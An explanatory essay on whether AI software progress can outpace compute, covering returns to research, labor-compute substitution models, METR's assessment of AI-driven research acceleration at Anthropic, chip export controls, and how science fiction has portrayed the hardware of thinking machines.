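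Scale-dependent improvements could in principle inflate Anthropic's estimate of its algorithmic progress. But in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) thinks the effect is small because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before the scale of training has changed much.

Kaplan gave algorithms most of the credit but wrote that compute may still be the most important resource for AI research. Both can be true, because researchers also use compute to test new algorithms. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) attributes much of Anthropic's recent speed-up to having more compute for experiments. The compute total for the final training run does not include those experiments.

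### Growth in spending and chips

In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing by about 3× a year. Much of Anthropic's added computing power probably goes to running models for customers and testing new ideas, since the final training runs for most of its 2026 models stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP.

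The world's supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than this. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

If the largest training runs keep growing by 3.6× a year while the chip supply grows by 2.5×, their share of the world's AI computing power will double about every two years. That can't continue indefinitely. Once training compute grows only as fast as the chip supply, software's share of the growth in effective compute will be 55% if efficiency improves 3× a year, 66% at 6× and 72% at 10×. These figures assume that software progress won't slow down when compute growth does.

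## Can algorithms improve without more computing power?

Software progress may slow when compute grows more slowly, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. How much it slows depends on how far research insight can substitute for hardware. The extreme possibility is a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own algorithms faster and faster on existing chips. A forecaster who extrapolated only the supply of chips would miss this.

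### Why ideas need testing at scale

Many ideas that help a small model don't help a large one. Anson Ho of Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and said that lots of innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other ideas help only large models. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, or teaching it to reason at length, would probably have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2, but both became very important at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

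Suppose a lab has 10²⁶ FLOP a year for experiments. It can run 10,000 small tests of 10²² FLOP each, or ten large ones of 10²⁵. If AI systems supply a million new ideas, the lab can still run only ten large tests. But it can choose those ten more carefully, remove bugs before it starts, and stop failing runs early. Extra thinking therefore replaces some compute, though there is disagreement about how much.

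Better algorithms also reduce the computing power that some experiments need. If training becomes three times as efficient, the same chips can train three times as many models of a given capability. But this doesn't help researchers test ideas that require the largest training runs, because the number of such runs depends only on the chips.

### The returns to software research

Economists who study this use a number called *r*, the returns to software research. Doubling all the research effort that people have ever put into AI software multiplies its efficiency by 2^r. If *r* is 1, doubling the effort doubles efficiency, and if *r* is 2, it quadruples efficiency. With both quantities set to 1 at the start:

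efficiency = (cumulative research effort)^r

*r* measures how productive researchers are. When the researchers are AIs, there is also a feedback loop, because more efficient software lets the same chips do more research. Suppose AI does all the research on fixed hardware, and the first doubling of cumulative effort takes 12 months. The second doubling requires twice as much work, but the AI now works 2^r times as fast, so it takes 12 × 2 / 2^r months. The table continues this calculation, updating the AI's speed only at the end of each doubling.

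| Doubling of cumulative effort | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 17 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| Third | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Fourth | 34 months | 12 months | 4.2 months |
| Fifth | 48 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| Total time | about 11 years | 5 years | under 3 years |
| Total efficiency gain | 5.7× | 32× | 181× |

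If *r* is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and progress speeds up until it approaches a physical limit. If *r* is below 1, efficiency keeps improving, but more and more slowly. The model assumes that a gain in training efficiency makes AI systems that do research more productive by the same proportion. But the number of these systems a company can run depends on how much computing power each one needs to run, which may improve at a different rate from training efficiency.

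Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1, and all are very uncertain. Ho thinks two of their inputs are wrong, and that the errors push the estimates in opposite directions.

The first error is that many estimates assume efficiency has grown by 3× a year, as Davidson and Daniel Eth have pointed out. Researchers calculate *r* from past growth rates:

r = log(yearly growth in efficiency) / log(yearly growth in cumulative effort)

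If cumulative effort tripled every year (an invented rate) and efficiency also tripled, *r* would be 1. If efficiency instead grew 10× a year, which is Ho's best guess, *r* would be about 2.1.

The second error is that the estimates attribute all software progress to research effort, when some of it came from using scale-dependent improvements with more compute. Forethought calculates that growth in training compute accounted for about half of the efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025. Removing that half would lower *r* from 2.1 to about 1.05. The two corrections nearly cancel in this example, and the result is too close to 1 to tell which way the feedback loop would go.

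Ho came to think that a software intelligence explosion was less likely than he had believed, but still possible. He put the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year at about 15%. One way would be to find new methods that greatly improve results at today's scale. Ho suspects that these are hard to find, since researchers would otherwise have found them already, though he accepts that much more capable AI researchers might succeed. Another way would be to use better data. If AI systems can keep designing better practice tasks for their successors, they may make rapid progress without larger training runs.

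Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates AI-run research with compute held constant. In the year after AI takes over the research, overall AI progress could easily be more than 3 times as fast as before and might be more than 10 times, but 30 times would take a major change in methods. The simulations count software as half of recent progress, so with compute constant, fitting three years of AI progress into one takes six years' worth of software progress. Forethought doesn't think readers should trust the exact numbers, and the results depend on the same uncertain estimates of *r*.

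### How far labor can replace compute

The simple feedback loop leaves out compute for experiments. To include it, economists use a formula with a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. If labor and compute are equally important at the start, it is:

pace of progress = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is research labor, C is compute for experiments, and both start at 1. The number ρ describes how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, the two are complements, so a shortage of either eventually holds back progress, however much there is of the other. If ρ is positive, they are substitutes, and enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute. If ρ is zero, the formula becomes √(L × C).

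The table shows how much faster research would go if labor increased while compute stayed the same.

| Increase in research labor | ρ = −1 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 1.8× | 2.8× | 3.2× |
| 100× | 2.0× | 6.0× | 10× |
| 10,000× | 2.0× | 15× | 100× |
| Unlimited | 2× | 32× | unlimited |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses the middle case, in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. At that speed, each month would still bring two and a half years of software progress. The height of the limit therefore matters more for forecasting than its existence, although many economists would take any such limit as an argument against an explosion.

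Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labor and compute can replace each other in AI research. Using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, they looked at how the laboratories' mix of research compute and staff changed as their relative cost changed. If laboratories buy much more compute when it becomes cheaper relative to researchers, the two are probably good substitutes.

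Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of their model. The first counts all research compute equally, and in that version labor and compute are substitutes. The second accounts for the growing size of the largest models by counting how many experiments a laboratory can run near that size, and in that version labor and compute are complements. The laboratories had far more compute in 2024 than in 2014, but each large experiment also needed far more of it. The answer therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments, which Whitfill and Wu's data can't settle.

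The data are also thin. Anthropic dates from 2021 and DeepSeek from 2023, so the four companies provide at most a few dozen yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess many of the figures. A formula that fits small changes in the mix of research labor and compute may be wrong about the very large changes that matter for an explosion, since none of the companies has had a thousand times more research labor with the same compute.

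Another simple model, by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, is between the two results. Tadepalli gives it as:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Here extra labor always speeds up progress, but less than proportionally. If compute stays fixed, 10 times as much labor makes progress about 3.5 times as fast. This weaker effect also raises the threshold for a self-sustaining speed-up. When efficiency doubles, research speeds up by a factor of only 2^0.55, so *r* has to be above 1 / 0.55, or about 1.8. The estimate of 2.1 in the example above would pass this threshold, but the corrected estimate of 1.05 would not.

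### METR's investigation at Anthropic

AI does a growing share of AI research, so we can look for these effects inside companies. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They saw internal benchmark scores, training compute figures and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

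Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch capability index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it. If so, extra research labor is now producing software progress much faster than before.

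The confidence interval understates how uncertain the size of the speed-up is. According to Lorica, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Most of the benchmarks have clear right answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found in April that reasoning models had been improving two to three times as fast as earlier models on three measures, mostly of math and programming. It found no acceleration on a fourth, which allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Part of what looks like faster research may therefore come from a training method that works especially well when a computer can check the answers.

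Employees report much larger effects on their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That is twice what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. In Greenblatt's model, 12 times as much labor with unchanged compute would make progress about 3.9 times as fast (12^0.55), double what METR measured. People may be overestimating their own productivity, or the newest model's effects may not have shown up in the results yet.

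The amount of code gives a lower figure. METR (2026) noted in July that Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If coding had taken half of a researcher's time, total output would rise by a factor of √8, or about 2.8, under a standard economic model. In Greenblatt's model, that increase makes progress 1.8 times as fast with no extra compute, which is almost exactly what METR measured. The agreement may be partly luck, since the calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before and that AI helps only with coding.

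Anthropic's hardware wasn't fixed, however. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. If R&D compute grew in step with research labor, then under Greenblatt's model 55% of the combined effect would come from labor and 45% from compute. Taking 55% of METR's 80% leaves 44% for AI, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that the share is below half. This doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, which is a different use of the chips. But Anthropic's compute was already growing quickly before the speed-up, so only an increase in that growth rate could help explain the speed-up. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI was useful, AI also deserves some credit for their effect.

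METR saw no evidence that a shortage of compute for training or experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It wasn't confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as more data came in. The finding is also hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz took the absence of clear bottlenecks as a reason to expect AI-run research soon. That is reasonable if Anthropic can keep buying chips, but the finding is much weaker evidence about what would happen if it couldn't.

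### OpenAI's spending on agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) used by the company's researchers completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

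The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000 a year, which is comparable to a well-paid researcher's salary. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its list prices. These sums cover only the agents, not the experiments that researchers run. Labor is hard to separate from compute once AI does the work, because agents need chips too. If the amount of hardware is fixed, every chip that runs an agent is unavailable for experiments.

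OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If losing 30% of compute is about as bad as losing 40% of the staff, a model like Greenblatt's would give compute a weight of about 0.59 and labor 0.41, making compute somewhat more important than in Greenblatt's version. This is only a rough inference from hypothetical questions. Staff who keep their agents can also manage with fewer colleagues, so their answers understate how valuable people would be without AI.

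OpenAI's use of AI agents has grown far more than its measured pace of progress. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, agents' working time rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year on its internal version of the capability index since August 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for leading models since late 2024 is 14 points a year, so OpenAI's pace is only about 17% faster. The comparison is loose because the periods overlap and the indexes differ. Researchers also said the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people, though some pretraining researchers had developed ideas with an agent.

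OpenAI's researchers have run more experiments as agents have done more of the work. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). But by then the researchers had more compute as well as better agents, so the record doesn't show what agents would have achieved without the extra compute. OpenAI expects that compute could become a more important constraint as agents remove others.

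### What chip restrictions can show

Limits on chip supply come closer to a natural experiment. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, yet the best Chinese models have stayed within months of the leading American ones. If algorithms couldn't improve without plenty of hardware, Chinese companies should have fallen steadily further behind. DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within a few months and with less training compute.

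This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a large shortage of compute causes only a short delay when effective compute is growing quickly. Suppose a Chinese laboratory has methods as good as the leader's but a tenth of the training compute. Its delay would be:

delay in years = log 10 / log(yearly growth in effective compute)

If effective compute grows by 10.7× a year, the delay is about 12 months, and at 36× a year it is about 8 months. A laboratory with that little hardware could therefore stay within a year of the leader just by keeping up with the leader's methods.

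Followers can also learn those methods without discovering them themselves. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how ideas spread through gossip, researchers who change jobs, and public information that lets other laboratories reconstruct a method. Once one laboratory succeeds, others put more effort into the same goal. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. This shows that people with little compute can copy an advance quickly, but DeepMind had already done the compute-intensive search for a method that worked.

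Distillation makes the comparison even less reliable, because a Chinese model that learned from an American one also benefited from the computing power used to train the American model. Ho thinks this may explain part of DeepSeek's quick progress, though he also cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that distillation doesn't fully explain how Chinese laboratories have been catching up. Nobody outside the companies knows how much it contributed.

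Under the restrictions, Chinese companies could still rent advanced Nvidia chips in data centers abroad, until new American rules began to limit this in November 2026. That month The Business Times, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, cited unnamed sources who said the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses those chips entirely.

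If each release still improves on the last by about as much as before, Moonshot would progress half as fast. Its researchers then couldn't fully replace the lost hardware with better ideas, but they could still make substantial progress without it. But Moonshot's estimate is a forecast, and a company that wants chips has a reason to emphasize how much it needs them. Part of any delay could also come from having fewer chips to serve customers, or from American companies' efforts to stop distillation, which would remove a source of software progress at the same time.

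## The hardware that fiction gives its thinking machines

Many people first meet the idea of artificial intelligence in a novel or film, which may influence what they expect from real machines. Stories are evidence only of those expectations. Fiction writers usually give a thinking machine remarkable hardware, such as a computer with enough parts, a new kind of brain, or a processor of a certain speed. Real AI systems owe most of their abilities to training, which produces software that can run on many kinds of chips.

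Walton, in *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction*, looked at short fiction from about the last ten years and found that most of it leaves out training, data and the computing power they require. Hugh Howey's 2018 story "Machine Learning", about robots that build an elevator into space, contains almost nothing about machine learning. The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem made a similar complaint in 1969, when he attacked the facile thinking machines of most science fiction, according to Franklin's *Computers in Fiction* (2000).

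### Machines that wake up when they are big enough

In Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), a computer on the Moon that the narrator calls Mike becomes conscious because its owners keep adding to it. Its original job, calculating the paths of cargo ships, takes less than 1% of its time, so the lunar authorities attach more memory, more "neural nets" and equipment for controlling other computers. The narrator estimates that the human brain has about 10¹⁰ neurons. By its third year, Mike has more than one and a half times that many artificial neurons, and it becomes conscious. Psychologists in the novel believe that self-awareness appears automatically once a brain has enough connections.

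Arthur C. Clarke used the same idea in "Dial F for Frankenstein" (1964), in which the world's telephone network "comes alive", according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Computers*.

The number of parts in a machine hasn't predicted whether it can think. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, ten times the narrator's figure, so Mike wakes up with only about 15% as many as a person. Nvidia's V100 chip has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors, which is more than the number of artificial neurons in Mike. The real telephone network now connects billions of phones, each with billions of transistors, and shows no sign of coming alive. A transistor does much less than a neuron, so these examples don't rule out a much higher threshold for the number of parts. But a neural network of any size is useless until someone trains it, because its parameters usually start as random numbers.

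According to Scalzi's *Hollywood Totally Lied to Us About AI*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang prefers to call current AI "applied statistics". In Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010), digital creatures need more than a fast computer, because people have to raise them for years.

Heinlein's idea is partly right. Training larger networks has repeatedly produced new abilities, and some methods, such as teaching a model to reason at length, would have done little for small ones. Mike's owners, however, add hardware to a machine that is already running. Extra chips can help a trained model answer faster or reason for longer, but a larger network needs its own training.

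Heinlein also gave Mike ways to learn. A computer on Earth a tenth of Mike's size answers sooner, but Mike learns by reading everything it can get. To invent a riddle, it analyzes the 3,207 riddles it already has and uses the result to generate a new one at random. It also has about 11,000 jokes, and the narrator offers to take them home a hundred at a time and sort them into those that stay funny and those that are funny only once. With enough sorted jokes, Mike can work out the difference for itself, which engineers now call learning from labeled examples.

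Stories like these are about machines becoming self-aware, while forecasts of human-level AI are about what work machines can do. A program might do all of a person's intellectual work without anyone knowing whether it is conscious. A forecaster who imagines human-level AI as a sudden awakening may overlook a machine that gets better at one kind of work after another.

### Intelligence in a special device

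Isaac Asimov's robots think with "positronic" brains. A positron is the antimatter counterpart of an electron, and the two destroy each other when they meet. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Positronic Robots* dismisses the technology as "sheer double-talk" and adds that Asimov was the first to admit it. Langford (1990), in *Dangerous Thoughts*, mocked it by taking the physics seriously. Each collision would release 1.022 million electronvolts of energy as gamma rays, so standing near a robot would be extremely dangerous, and more so when it was thinking hard.

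Asimov assumed that the design of a robot's brain fixes how it thinks, and this assumption matters more than his choice of particle. His robots obey the Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids harming people, because the laws are built into their brains. A modern AI model's behavior depends mainly on its parameters, which developers can change with more training and copy to any group of suitable chips with enough memory. Anthropic, for example, runs its Claude models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon.

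*Terminator 2* (1991) comes closer to the real technology. Robo Culture Wiki's *Terminator II* explains that the film's machines can learn because of a "neural net processor" that the computer scientist Miles Dyson develops. Neural networks did turn out to be the successful approach, but as software running on chips that manufacturers had first developed for video games.

In a scene that the director cut from *Terminator 2*, the heroes restart a robot's processor so that it can learn. *Terminator 2 in 3D reminds us what we've still got to learn* (2017), an article on the Australian news site InDaily, rated this highly plausible because of recent progress in deep learning. Real models are similar in that developers usually keep their parameters fixed once they are in use, but developers can start training them again without touching the hardware.

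A forecaster who thinks of intelligence as a device might wait for someone to invent the right processor and miss what researchers were already doing with graphics cards. This view can also mislead people about safety. In *Terminator 2*, Miles Dyson bases his work on a chip from a robot from the future, and the heroes try to prevent a nuclear war by destroying the chip and his research. Doing the same would do little to stop a program with copies in several data centers.

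Developers could not have increased training compute so quickly without specialized chips. These chips make training and running a model cheaper, but the model's abilities depend on its design, its data and how much training it gets.

Writers may move on to a new device as the old one becomes familiar. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on computers notes that authors may turn to quantum computers when a story needs true AI, because ordinary computers are now too domesticated.

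### A speed in FLOP/s

Rudy Rucker specified 100 gigaflops (10¹¹ FLOP/s) for the thinking machines in his novel *Software* (1982). He later raised the figure to 300 petaflops (3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s), three million times as much.

Nvidia's H100 chip, with a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, is ten thousand times as fast as the first figure, but it would take 300 of them to match the second. Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, lies between the two. If computing gets ten times cheaper every four years, a forecaster who used the second figure would predict a date about 26 years later than one who used the first:

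4 × log₁₀(3 × 10¹⁷ / 10¹¹) ≈ 26 years

Real computers have passed both speeds. The fastest supercomputers reached 10¹¹ FLOP/s in the early 1990s, and Fugaku passed 3 × 10¹⁷ in 2020. Neither achievement produced human-level AI, because that also requires the right program, memory and training. A speed figure leaves these out, even though its precision can make it look complete.

*That Miraculous Josephson Junction*, an essay named after a superconducting switch, criticizes Rucker's *Software* for skipping the difficult part. Rucker describes how the brain works in some detail and then ignores those details. In the story, robots can eat pieces of a man's brain and turn him into a program. The essay objects that the story treats the program as the same man, even though it is a digital model of a very analog system and runs on a distant superconducting computer. Building fast hardware would be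 easier than working out which details of the brain to copy and how to copy them.

### Giant computers and data centers

Critics have also mocked fiction for making its computers too big. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says that most writers of the late 1940s and afterwards failed to foresee the microprocessor. A. E. van Vogt imagined a computer the size of a building, and a 1959 book by John Wyndham has people still using punched cards in 2044. In Howard Fast's story "The Martian Shop", also from 1959, a computer fits into a six-inch cube, which is meant to be beyond any foreseeable human technology.

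Franklin traces the giant computers of fiction to the real ones of the 1940s and 1950s. Writers in those decades also gave robots brains small enough to fit inside a skull, so they had no consistent view of how much hardware an intelligent machine needs and copied the size of the computers they knew or of the human head.

The giant computers look more sensible now than they did when personal computers were new, because most people use the strongest AI models by connecting to a data center, a large building full of chips. Murray Leinster described a similar arrangement in "A Logic Named Joe" (1946), where every home has a screen and keyboard connected to central computers that answer questions. Heinlein's Mike resembles a cloud-computing company, since it runs the Moon's telephones and air supply and its owners lease its services to banks.

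Unlike the single enormous mind of fiction, a data center can run thousands of copies of the same model alongside unrelated programs, and its operator can move the model to another building. The giant computers of fiction were a more accurate picture of where people would put their computers than of how those computers would become intelligent.

### From a story to a forecast

LessWrong's *Generalization from Fictional Evidence* defines its title term as the mistake of drawing conclusions about the real world from statements that someone invented and selected for a story. It traces the term to a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2003.

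Yudkowsky (2007) pointed out in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* that stories contain no probabilities. He imagined a hero who carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%. Nobody could enjoy such a story, so an author has to choose one weapon. Carlsmith could attach probabilities to his estimates of the brain's computing power, but a novelist likewise has to choose one figure for a machine's hardware, and readers see none of the uncertainty.

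A story also suggests which possibility to consider. Yudkowsky treats the future in *The Matrix*, where machines keep people in capsules, as a "100-bit proposition". Each bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities, so this is like picking one out of 2¹⁰⁰. After 98 bits, four possibilities remain, and a few more bits would nearly settle which is right. Most of the evidence is therefore needed to find the right possibility to consider, and someone who begins by asking whether the film will come true has skipped this step. Someone who asks when engineers will invent a neural net processor has likewise assumed that AI depends on a new device.

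This happens even when people don't believe the story. Nobody hid in a shelter on August 29, 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* films, but Yudkowsky found that people mention the plot as if it were a historical case from another planet. He once did this himself, in a discussion about whether connecting brains to computers would make people much more intelligent. Someone cited an advanced but not very powerful character from a Vernor Vinge novel, and Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware. Then he realized that he was using a fictional character's hardware to defend a claim about the real world.

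Yudkowsky's argument is sound as a warning, but it doesn't show how much stories affect forecasts. He relied on anecdotes and on psychological research suggesting that even a brief glimpse of a word can change people's estimates. He cited no experiment in which a novel or film changed anyone's forecast of AI, and psychologists have since failed to reproduce many of the best-known results on this kind of influence. Researchers could test the effect directly and fairly simply by giving half of a group a story in which a robot needs 100 gigaflops and the other half the same story with 300 petaflops, then asking everyone how much computing power human-level AI requires.

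Writers can reply that they never meant to predict anything. Clarke (1977), in *Communications in the Second Century of the Telephone*, said that "far from predicting the future, science fiction often exorcises it", because describing a bad future may help people avoid it. Others see AI fiction as a way of writing about the present. Walton, who is skeptical of the genre's value for understanding AI, describes the common view that its machines let writers explore subjects such as slavery, labor and love. Scalzi thinks film AIs descend from the monsters of myth and literature, with machinery added as an explanation. In his account, the Terminator is a golem and the machines of *The Matrix* are vampires.

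This is a good defense of the writers, but it gives forecasters even less reason to rely on the hardware in their stories. If the positronic brain is there to make a story about obedience work, it isn't an estimate of what intelligence needs. Fiction's assumptions about hardware can still spread, since Walton also finds that the technology industry takes many of its ideas from science fiction.

Clarke also made forecasts outside his fiction. In the same speech, he predicted that well before 2076 people would be able to say "Get me Bill Smith" to a machine and have it place the call. He thought this would take a device at least as good as a human brain within a limited area, and he expected such a device to arrive if the trends of recent decades continued. By the early 2010s, phones could do it with programs that had learned from recordings of speech, using far less computing power than a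 brain has.
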